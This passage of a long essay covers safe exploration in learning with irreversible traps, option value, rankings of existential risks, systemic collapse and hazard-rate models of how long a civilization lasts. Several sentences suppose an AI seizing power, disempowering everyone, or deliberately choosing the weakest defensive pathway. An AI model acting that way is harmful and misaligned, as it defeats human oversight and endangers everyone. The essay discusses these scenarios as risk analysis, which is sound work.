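The theorem is a strong argument against insisting on this kind of guarantee, but a weaker one against learners that are willing to leave some possibilities untested. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a learner that starts with beliefs about how likely each world is and maximizes its expected reward. One action always gives a reward of one half. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 after that, or else it gives nothing forever. The learner should try the second action early on. But if it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it should be 99 per cent sure that the action will never give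 a reward, and another attempt is no longer worth losing the half. The learner may miss the larger reward by giving up, but maximizing expected reward doesn't require it to test every possibility.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out. But he had a good theory of what would happen, and Popper's scientists also reject most bad ideas by criticism before anybody acts on them, so the theorem does not refute Popper. It does count against the view that a society should never permanently give up any line of experiment, because a society that followed this advice would be in much the same position as the learner in the proof.

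### Prior knowledge and pessimism

The simplest way to avoid traps is to know where they are. Some theorists give the learner a complete list of forbidden actions, while others give it one policy that is certain to be safe. Either can work, but someone must first acquire the knowledge. Kosoy argues that any learner needs some prior knowledge to deal with traps, and that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do. Much of it is intuitive, which makes it hard to pass on. A society's rules and safeguards can likewise protect people who never saw the danger themselves.

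A learner can also be cautious without its designers having to list the events they are worried about. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that ranks its theories of the world by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those theories. The paper proves that, if the threshold is high enough, the learner will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before.

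The protection this provides depends on the chosen share. Suppose a learner gives three theories probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 per cent, and only the third implies that some new action would be fatal. A learner that is 95 per cent pessimistic stops after the first two, which cover 96 per cent, and ignores a 4 per cent chance of ruin. At 97 per cent, it would also consider the third theory and take the danger into account. But the more theories the learner considers, the fewer new things it will try, and in earlier experiments extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The calculations are also far too large to carry out exactly in a realistic world. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the learner hand decisions to a mentor, who explores on its behalf. In the long run, the learner does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to ask for help. But the guarantee covers only the learner's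 own actions, so the mentor could still cause the first disaster.

### Asking a mentor

Kosoy proved in 2019 that a learner with an adviser can keep its regret low even in a world with traps. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The learner acts for itself only when it is confident that an action is safe, and it can eventually do better than the adviser. The proof covers only a limited number of states and possible worlds, whereas people rarely face exactly the same situation twice.

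Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allowed for an unlimited variety of situations. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the learner's overall chance of survival is the product of all its payoffs. A 99.9 per cent chance in each round gives only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They therefore want the learner's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero, and they want the learner to ask the mentor for help less and less often.

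Their first result is that, in general, no learner can both avoid catastrophe and rarely ask for help. They divide the possible situations into many small sections and let the safer action in each be A or B, independently of the others. A learner that rarely asks for help never learns which action is safer in most sections, so it has to guess, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a little danger, but over a long enough run catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would have avoided it every time.

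The second result is more hopeful. Suppose that the mentor's policy is simple enough for a learner to pick up by ordinary trial and error in a world without catastrophes. Suppose also that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. In symbols, if x is the present situation and y is an earlier one, the extra risk from using the mentor's advice about y is at most

L × (distance between x and y)

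where L is a constant. The learner then follows its best guess in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The familiarity test keeps each mistake small, and ordinary learning keeps mistakes rare. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for longer and longer runs, both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help go to zero.

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to learners that must collect rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and whose actions affect where they end up. They measure regret against the path the mentor would have taken, so a learner trapped in a bad state gets no credit for doing as well as possible from there. They prove that regret per step still shrinks to zero, as does the rate at which the learner asks the mentor for help.

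The progress can be very slow, however. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on the share of steps that need help falls roughly as

T^(−1/(2n+2))

With one number and a million steps, this is about 3 per cent. With ten numbers it is still about 53 per cent, leaving out constants that could make it worse. The learner must also judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which is an unsolved problem for real AI systems. And it learns only from the mentor, so it can't use a survivable accident as a warning, as someone might become more careful with food after food poisoning.

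### Learning with no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner safely do nothing. At each step, the learner can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a course of action, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Committing is beneficial in thoroughly familiar situations, and its value changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had committed.

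In this setting, a learner that commits at the first step without checking how strange its situation is can provably have infinite expected regret if extremely strange situations are common enough. But even a cautious learner has no safe place to begin exploring if every situation is very far from anything familiar, and in that case no method can guarantee good results.

When some situations are familiar enough, a cautious learner can bring its average regret to zero by experimenting only within a trusted region around what it knows. It divides the region into small cells and stops using any cell where the evidence shows that committing does harm. It always abstains outside the region.

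The radius of the trusted region grows with the logarithm of T, the number of steps the learner will run, so going from a thousand steps to a million doubles it. A longer run justifies bigger experiments because the learner has more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the errors in their model are irreparable only for a run of a given length, since a long enough run could make up for any loss. This makes their result too optimistic as a model of extinction. They suggest that later work should use traps that no amount of time can repair.

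### What waiting is worth

Economists had studied a simpler version of the problem decades earlier. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to delay an irreversible choice, even for someone indifferent to risk. The value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives is called option value.

Suppose a government could gain 10 by flooding a valley for a dam. There is a 10 per cent chance that the valley contains the only specimens of a plant worth 200. A survey would delay the project, cost 2 and settle the question. The expected values are

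acting now: 10 − (0.1 × 200) = −10

waiting: (0.9 × 10) − 2 = 7

Abandoning the dam is worth 0, so the government should wait for the survey and build only if the plant isn't there. Waiting can be better even when building at once is worthwhile. With a 3 per cent chance of losing the plant, building at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7.7. The government should skip the survey only if the chance is below about 1.05 per cent. If the plant were worth 2 million, that threshold would be about one in a million.

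The case for waiting depends on what people will learn in the meantime. Suppose the survey finds the plant only half the time when it is there. After a clear result there is still about a 5.3 per cent chance that the plant is in the valley, and building has an expected value of about −0.5. The government would then abandon the dam whatever the survey found, so it should not pay for the survey. Delay can also be dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a flood will strike a town downstream during the survey and do damage worth 200, and that building the dam at once would prevent this. Waiting would then be worth 7 − (0.1 × 200) = −13, which is worse than the −10 from building now. Deutsch objects to slowing down discovery for this reason, since an asteroid or a plague may arrive while people wait. Option value therefore supports delay mainly when people use it to learn something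 that could change their decision.

### What carries over to a civilization

A civilization has no mentor, because although scientists can advise a government about engineered viruses, none of them has seen another civilization survive inventing them. The nearest substitute is past practice, which people know to be survivable because they have survived it. But continuing past practice is less safe than abstaining is in Liaw and Plaut's model, where doing nothing can never cause a loss. A really new technology may also resemble the model's worst case, in which everything is unfamiliar.

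People, however, can reason about what they have not tried. They can calculate, test parts of a danger separately and reject a plan on paper, which the learner facing the two buttons cannot do. The impossibility results therefore show that trial alone cannot provide all the knowledge people need, not that people can discover fatal mistakes only by making them. The assumption that similar situations carry similar risks is part of what people must bring to trial, and it can be wrong. For example, a slightly larger lump of plutonium behaves much like a smaller one until it is big enough to sustain a chain reaction.

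A civilization also has people in many places, so it can try different options at once. Suppose two separate settlements face the two buttons, and one presses A while the other presses B. They do no better on average than a single settlement that tosses a coin, since half flourish on average in either case. But the chance of losing everything falls from 50 per cent to zero. If the survivors can resettle the ruined place after 100 steps, the total regret stops at about 50 instead of growing for ever. People learned which mushrooms are deadly in roughly this way, as neighbours survived to learn from the deaths of those who ate them.

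Dividing bets works only if ruin stays where it began and the survivors can see what caused it. The same condition applies to Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, under which parts of a system fail so that the whole can learn. A local crop failure or a bankrupt bank usually meets it. Mirror bacteria that spread around the world would not, and neither would an AI system that could disempower everyone. With dangers like these, all of humanity gets only one try, even if one country's laboratory makes the choice.

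## Whether fatal risks form a short list or an open class

Some of the learners that theorists describe avoid traps by working from a complete list of them. A civilization could do the same if only a few kinds of mistake could end it and people knew what they were. If there is no limit to the kinds of fatal mistake, people could guard against everything on today's list and still be killed by something that isn't on it.

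### Two lists, eighteen years apart

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes in 2002. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but never become "posthuman", his word for beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. In a "shriek", they become posthuman but achieve only a narrow part of what would be worth having. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually loses what people value. The four classes contain nineteen named dangers, and each class also has an entry called "something unforeseen", because Bostrom thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk.

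Ord's table in *The Precipice* gives his personal estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird's (2020) database of such estimates lists many of Ord's figures alongside those from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. These two sets of figures and Bostrom's ranking don't measure quite the same thing. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, survey respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, and Ord also counted permanent collapse and permanent dystopia.

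| Danger | Bostrom's rank among bangs, 2002 | Survey median, 2008 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 4th | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 5th | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers | 7th | none | 1 in 30 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1st | 5% | part of "other", 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 2nd | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 11th | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | left out | none | 1 in 10,000 |
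| Natural pandemics | 9th | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 10th | none | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All dangers | at least 25%, for existential disaster of any kind | 19% | 1 in 6 |

Ord's figures make a good case for a short list. If the dangers are independent, their combined risk is about 18 per cent, close to his total of one in six. AI accounts for more than half of the sum of the individual risks, and AI and engineered pandemics together account for about 70 per cent. Bostrom had already named both in 2002.

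Naming a danger can also help people deal with it. In 2002 astronomers expected an object at least a kilometre wide to hit the Earth about once every half a million years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, and they had catalogued only a small fraction of the dangerous ones. They have since found about 95 per cent of the asteroids that size and worked out their paths. The estimated chance of such an impact in the next century has fallen to about 1 in 120,000 because astronomers know more about these asteroids, although the actual danger is the same as before.

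The same table also contains the best evidence against a closed list. Ord gave unforeseen human-made dangers a 1 in 30 chance, which is about a sixth of the sum of his estimates and more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war. His "other" category includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Together, the two categories make up more than a quarter of the sum.

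### How far to trust the figures

Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird finds even that surprisingly confident. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 per cent. Ord's figure is more than 16,000 times higher, though it also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction.

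Experts can disagree widely even when they use the same method. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of the probability of fatal risks. Two of them estimated the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both teams multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

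Ranking adds its own bias, called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten dangers each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. At least one danger will almost certainly be estimated at 1 in 100 and go to the top of the list. The bias is largest for the most speculative dangers, because their estimates have the most room for error. This is a reason to distrust the top of any ranking, but it doesn't show that a particular danger is overrated.

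The evidence is better for the low estimates of natural risk than for the high estimates of technological risk. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. As of 2025 researchers had no comparable record for engineered germs or AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad. Many specialists therefore share Ord's worry, but the survey can't establish that they are right, because none of them has seen such an event either.

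About four years after the book came out, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He thought climate risk had fallen partly because countries were on course to emit less carbon than the worst scenarios assumed, so people had reduced the danger. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees, so part of the danger had probably never existed. On AI, he noted that language models were not inherently agents, so his original scenario of an AI seizing power did not directly apply to them. Developers have since made agents out of language models, as he expected. His 2020 table is best read as one careful person's estimates at the time.

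### What earlier lists missed

If nobody can predict future knowledge, as Popper argued, nobody can list the dangers it will bring. A scientist listing them in 1930 might have included plague and poison gas, but would have had no reason to add a nuclear chain reaction, which Szilard thought of three years later. Karel Čapek had already written a play in which robots wipe out humanity, but this wasn't a practical worry because computers didn't exist yet.

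People also overlook dangers that have been there all along. Scientists began to take asteroid impacts seriously as a cause of mass extinction only after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Even a well-known danger can have effects that people haven't noticed. Governments had possessed nuclear weapons for nearly forty years before researchers worked out that smoke from burning cities might darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

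Bostrom's 2002 list has held up fairly well by comparison. He put nanotechnology first, but specialists now worry about it much less than about AI. He left out supervolcanoes as too unlikely, but Ord rated them a hundred times more dangerous than asteroids, which Bostrom included. These are mostly changes in ranking. Over eighteen years, no major danger appeared that didn't fit under some heading on the 2002 list, which suggests that a good list can be useful for a couple of decades.

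This evidence has two limitations. Bostrom and Ord worked at the same Oxford institute, so their lists may agree partly because they talked to each other. And none of the listed catastrophes has happened, so nobody has been able to check either list against actual cases.

Neither Bostrom's list nor Ord's table has an entry for mirror bacteria, but Bostrom's "genetically engineered biological agent" is broad enough to cover them. His example was a doomsday virus. Stockpiling vaccines against such a virus would give little protection against an organism that immune systems might not recognize and that could also attack crops. Whether the list omits mirror bacteria therefore depends on how broad its headings are, and a heading broad enough to cover every risk may not help anyone decide what to prepare for.

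### Sorting by cause, by outcome and by what breaks

People can always make a list of fatal risks complete by using broad enough categories. Every disaster is either natural or human-made, for instance, but those two categories give almost no guidance. More specific categories give more guidance but leave gaps, which is why Bostrom and Ord both needed an entry for the unforeseen.

Sorting risks by outcome comes closer to giving a complete list. Ord's three outcomes, extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, leave few obvious gaps, and a new technology would not add a fourth. But people must agree on what counts as a loss, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that they don't. They point out that on Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much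 technological progress. They expect most people to find that odd. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad, and Cremer and Kemp recommend studying it separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

The difficulty is smaller for error correction, because the test is whether people can still find and fix their mistakes. The peaceful society in Cremer and Kemp's example might pass, but it would fail if it could not deflect an asteroid or if its customs prevented anyone from proposing a change.

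*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead sorts disasters by three features: which critical system fails, how the failure spreads across the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. An engineered plague harms the human body, spreads by copying itself and travelling with passengers, and becomes catastrophic if governments notice it too late. A large volcanic eruption damages the food supply by spreading particles through the upper atmosphere, and becomes catastrophic if people have not stored enough food. A nuclear war could damage the food supply in almost the same way, with smoke in place of volcanic gases. This classification therefore places the eruption and the war close together, although their causes have little in common.

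Even if fatal risks have endless causes, the list of things people need to survive may be short. People need air, water, food, a tolerable temperature, working bodies and some social order, and any cause that kills them has to take away at least one of these. They can protect these things without foreseeing what will threaten them. For example, someone who could grow enough food without sunlight would be safer from volcanoes, asteroids, nuclear winter and any unforeseen cause of dark skies.

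A finite list of pathways gives less protection against an opponent who can choose among them. Suppose there are five pathways, and people can stop a disaster 99 per cent of the time on four of them and half the time on the fifth. If disasters arrive by a random pathway, about 11 per cent get through. If a terrorist or a hostile AI picks the weakest pathway, 50 per cent do. The list therefore gives less protection against AI, which was the largest item in Ord's table.

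Some catastrophes also do not damage the physical systems. People under a permanent tyranny may have plenty of air, food and water but be unable to change their institutions. Rulers could destroy that ability in many ways, such as surveillance, propaganda or control of the only AI systems capable of running the economy. "Social order" is therefore a much vaguer entry than "food", and it again includes an endless variety of causes.

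### Disasters with no single cause

Listing hazards also means assuming that each one does its damage separately. In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas used the phrase "boring apocalypses" for catastrophes that lack a single spectacular cause. They distinguished a hazard from the vulnerability that lets it do harm and the exposure that puts people in its way. A drought is a hazard, a country that grows only one crop is vulnerable to it, and everyone who eats that crop is exposed. A drought that is a nuisance in one century may therefore cause a famine in another.

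In 2020, David Manheim went further with his fragile world hypothesis, which treats a certain kind of complexity as a source of risk in itself. Bostrom's vulnerable world is endangered by the discovery of a black ball technology, but Manheim's fragile world is in danger even without one, because its parts depend on one another so closely that failures can spread in ways nobody planned or understood. This can happen even if each connection was sensible when it was made. For example, power stations need computer networks, which need electricity, and the engineers who repair both need food that arrives by lorry from hundreds of miles away.

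Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, similarly argue that much of the danger comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the global system and then interact. If so, a short list of causes would produce a long list of disasters. Ten hazards, for example, can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more. Most of these combinations probably matter little, but nobody has checked them all.

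Two shocks that a society could survive separately might destroy it if the second hits before it has recovered from the first, yet neither would appear on a list of fatal dangers. Suppose recovery takes ten years, and the second shock is unrelated to the first and has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it hits before the society has recovered is about 10 per cent. If recovery takes fifty years, the chance is about 40 per cent.

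Cremer and Kemp accuse their field of searching for "the one hazard to kill them all", and say this search leads to science fiction. They argue that researchers favour dangers such as AI because a complete story about how AI kills everyone is easier to imagine than to rule out. Better-documented problems like climate change, they say, look too small because they would not cause extinction on their own. They would rather ask how much any process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world and how people are likely to respond.

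In one of their examples, governments cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. This looks fairly safe by itself, but if a war or a solar storm stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. This risk is hard to place on a list of hazards because it comes from the combination of warming, a safeguard and something that interrupts the safeguard.

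Their criticism has had some effect. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, analysed 3,437 documents and found that the field began by considering large hazards separately and has since spread into subjects such as food security. But an asteroid ten kilometres wide would be devastating however well organized society was, and an AI that could disempower everyone would not need fragile supply chains. The systemic view also doesn't show that a chain of ordinary failures could kill everyone. A tightly connected world may collapse more easily, but closing the container ports would barely affect some isolated farmers and fishing communities. So the fragile world hypothesis is mainly about collapse, and how frightening it should be depends on whether people would recover.

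### Recovery from collapse

Recovery largely determines how long the list of irrecoverable dangers is. Suppose that nuclear war has a 2 per cent chance of bringing down civilization this century. If survivors fail to rebuild one time in twenty, the chance of an irrecoverable collapse is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

which is Ord's figure for nuclear war. If they fail half the time, it is ten times higher. A person who was sure that survivors would always rebuild could take collapse off the list altogether, leaving only dangers that kill everyone or lock the survivors in.

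Aird's database includes an estimate by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, that the danger of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29 per cent a year. Over a century that comes to about a quarter, around 250 times Ord's figure. Denkenberger multiplied the yearly chance of war by the damage a war would do to the distant future. To estimate the damage, he surveyed 31 researchers and received seven replies, including his own. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051 per cent a year.

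History gives some grounds for hope. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but most European states survived. Populations took roughly two centuries to recover, but people kept their books, crafts and farms. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors of a future catastrophe could reinvent it if they lost it.

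In other cases, recovery took centuries or was only partial. Rome had about a million inhabitants under the early emperors, shrank to a few tens of thousands, and did not pass a million again until the twentieth century. The Greeks stopped writing when their palace societies collapsed around 1200 BC. They started again about four centuries later, using letters borrowed from the Phoenicians. After Europeans reached the Americas, epidemics killed perhaps 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Many of its peoples survive, but the Aztec and Inca states never came back.

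In all these cases, there were outsiders to learn from. The Greeks learned from a neighbour that still had an alphabet, and Italian cities traded with places that had never collapsed. A worldwide collapse would leave no such outsiders. Industry is a particular worry because it began only once, in Britain, and other countries copied it. Bostrom noted that earlier generations had already dug up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, so a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first, though he allowed that surviving information could make it easier. The ruins would also contain a lot of refined metal, and survivors would have a large advantage over the original inventors because they would already know that things like vaccines and electric motors were possible.

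On balance, the evidence suggests that a society could probably recover from a collapse with many survivors, though perhaps only over centuries. The evidence is much weaker for a few thousand people in a ruined climate, since no society has gone through that. It is weaker still for recovery from dystopia. Every past tyranny has ended, often because rivals fought over the succession when a ruler died, or because foreigners defeated it. But a world government would have no foreign enemies, and one that handed its decisions to machines might not have a succession either.

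### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a list leaves out. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of observations, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

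Suppose a chemical works has recorded twenty accidents: nine leaks, six fires, two explosions, a flood, a power failure and an act of sabotage. Three types have occurred once, so the chance that the next accident will be of a new type is about

3 / 20 = 15 per cent

We can see why by removing each accident from the record in turn and asking whether the other nineteen would have prepared the managers for it. They would have known about leaks, fires and explosions, so only three of the twenty accidents (the flood, the power failure and the sabotage) would have surprised them.

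The estimate depends partly on how the managers sort accidents. If they count the flood and the power failure together as "outside events", only sabotage has happened once, and the estimate falls to 5 per cent. Lists of existential risks have the same problem, since mirror bacteria could be counted as a new risk or as part of one already listed. The formula also assumes that the mix of accidents stays the same, which is reasonable for a factory that makes the same product every year but not for a civilization that keeps inventing things.

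A fatal type of accident causes a worse problem, because nobody can record it even once. Suppose each accident also has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the works and its records. Only about 12 per cent of such factories would get through twenty accidents. On average, the survivors' records would show the same mix of leaks, fires and floods as the records of factories in no danger at all, so the Good-Turing estimate would be about the same for both groups. It measures how often managers should expect a new kind of accident that they will survive to record, and gives no information about fatal accidents.

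Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions can't be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow helps somewhat, since a factory that has survived a thousand accidents probably doesn't face a 10 per cent chance of destruction each time. But that evidence comes from the number of accidents survived, not their variety, and it can't show what kind would be fatal.

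People could apply the method to ideas instead, since they can list dangers without being exposed to them. Suppose three teams each list ten fatal risks without consulting one another. If six of the thirty entries are dangers that only one team listed, the next entry from a similar team has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being new. If the teams agreed on nearly everything, the combined list would look almost complete.

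But the teams would have to be independent, and in this field they rarely are. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's estimates, and Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors, mostly in the United States and Britain, had written many of the articles. When teams have read the same work, their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. Even independent teams can list only the risks their generation can imagine. Teams in 1930 might have produced identical lists, giving an estimate of zero unlisted risks, although all of them would have left out the atomic bomb.

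## How far risk must fall for a civilization to last

People do not need a complete list of fatal dangers to ask how long a civilization can last while some danger remains. The answer depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of an irrecoverable error in a given period, provided none has happened before. To survive n periods, a civilization has to get through every one of them, so its chance of doing so is

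S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the hazard rate in the first period, h₂ in the second, and so on.

### Why low risk is not enough

If the hazard rate stays at a constant h, the probability of surviving n periods is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. Making h smaller delays the end but does not prevent it. A civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its sum over all periods is finite.

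To see why, note that 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying over all the periods gives

S ≤ e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

so if the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to nothing. Now suppose the sum is finite and no single period is certain to be fatal. After some point, the remaining hazard rates must add up to less than one half. The chance of at least one disaster cannot be larger than the sum of the separate chances, so a civilization that reaches that point has a better than even chance of lasting for ever.

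The table compares three paths that all start at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for the present one.

| Path | Hazard rate in successive centuries | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, … | 16% | about 1 in 83 million | 0% |
| Slow fall | 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, … | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| Halving | 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, … | 70% | 70% | 70% |

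On the slow path, the hazard rate falls every century and is below 1 per cent by the hundredth, but the civilization still fails eventually. Its chance of surviving n centuries is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 and so on, which simplifies to 5/(n + 5) and approaches zero as n grows. Someone who applied Laplace's rule after four safe centuries would estimate exactly these hazard rates, so anyone who relies on that rule has to expect eventual ruin.

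On the halving path, the hazard rates add up to only one third. Most of the danger comes early, so a civilization that survives the first three centuries has about a 96 per cent chance of surviving all the rest.

### Existential security and the time of perils

Ord calls a lasting state of low risk existential security. *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes his book at length, includes his example in which humanity reduces existential risk to 1 per cent per century and keeps it there. Humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If it instead kept cutting the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, it would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. With a starting risk of one in six per century, the same rate of improvement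 would give only about a 17 per cent chance.

Ord compares total risk to a budget that people cannot renew and must spread over every later generation. He thinks steady reductions may be easier than they sound, because some measures, such as an institution that investigates new dangers, could lower the risk for many centuries. He adds that there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent, though this would not hold if new kinds of danger kept becoming possible.

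Lasting for ever is a stricter standard than people need. The post points out that if the last stars will die in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 per cent. But risks that low are hard to achieve. Even a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million centuries would require a constant risk below about 1 in 9.5 million per century. Natural dangers alone might exceed that, since their known upper limit is about 1 in 8,700 per century, so people might have to reduce them too.

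Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization is in special danger after science gives it the power to destroy itself. Some civilizations would limit what people may do and pass safely through this "time of perils", while others would perish. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk will stay high for a few centuries and then drop to a very low level if people survive. The halving path in the table has roughly this shape.

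### What high risk does to the value of the future

Many people who think present risk is high conclude that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, because the whole future is at stake. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that high risk makes the future less valuable to protect, unless the risk soon falls. In his simplest model, every century that people survive has the same value v, and the hazard rate is always r. The expected value of the future is then

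v(1 − r) / r

which is 4 centuries' worth if the risk is 20 per cent and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people can halve the risk, but only in this century. If the risk was 20 per cent, their chance of surviving the century rises by ten percentage points. Surviving is worth 5v, v for this century and v for each of the four more they can expect on average, so they gain 0.5v. If the risk was 2 per cent, their chance rises by only one point, but surviving is worth 50v, so they again gain 0.5v. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one extra century, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before.

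Supposing that later centuries will be better or more populous helps only a little. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20 per cent and about 50,000 when it is 0.2 per cent.

Reducing risk now is worth much more if the time of perils is short. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the perils last for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because people will probably not live to see the safe period. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One is in danger for a weekend, so it makes sense to put great effort into surviving. The other is in danger for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might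 do better to make the remaining days happy.

Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short. He thinks Sagan and Ord, who hope humanity will grow wiser, give too little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as many people to protect if humanity united, and he thinks risk has to fall by a much larger factor. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids, but for a long time they would offer little protection from a hostile AI or an engineered disease.

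One reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, suggests that it is reasonable to give a 5 or 10 per cent chance to some development that secures long-term survival, such as a benign superintelligent AI that neutralizes the other dangers, a possibility Thorstad sets aside. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the perils last only two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about eight centuries on average, instead of a tenth of a century. The arithmetic is correct, but the 5 per cent estimate still needs to be justified.

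Thorstad's argument also affects how much worse an irrecoverable error is than an ordinary disaster. If the hazard rate never fell, there would be no long future to lose, and the main reason to avoid such errors would be the harm to people alive now or soon after. That harm could still justify a great deal of caution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones found that most of the scenarios he considered justified spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations counted for nothing.

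### Growth that creates danger and pays for safety

A commenter on Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* expects people to spend more on staying alive as they become richer and smarter. Economists have worked out when this would happen. In *Life and Growth* (2013), Jones begins with a "Russian roulette" model in which each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills everyone in that generation. The generation does the research if, approximately,

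g > π / (1 − π) × (value of being alive ÷ value of consumption)

where both values are in the same units.

The ratio on the right depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is below 1, the ratio stays constant, so a society that accepts the gamble once will keep accepting it. If γ is 1 or more, the ratio rises with wealth, because a rich person gains little from more consumption but would lose a very pleasant life. Suppose γ is 2, research raises consumption by 2 per cent, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. People should stop taking the gamble when they are about 21 times as rich as somebody whose life is only just worth living.

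Jones also describes an economy in which some research saves lives. If γ is large enough, the best policy moves more and more workers and scientists into life-saving work, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. Death rates fall towards zero. But new consumer technologies create no danger in this model, so it cannot show whether a civilization would survive its own inventions.

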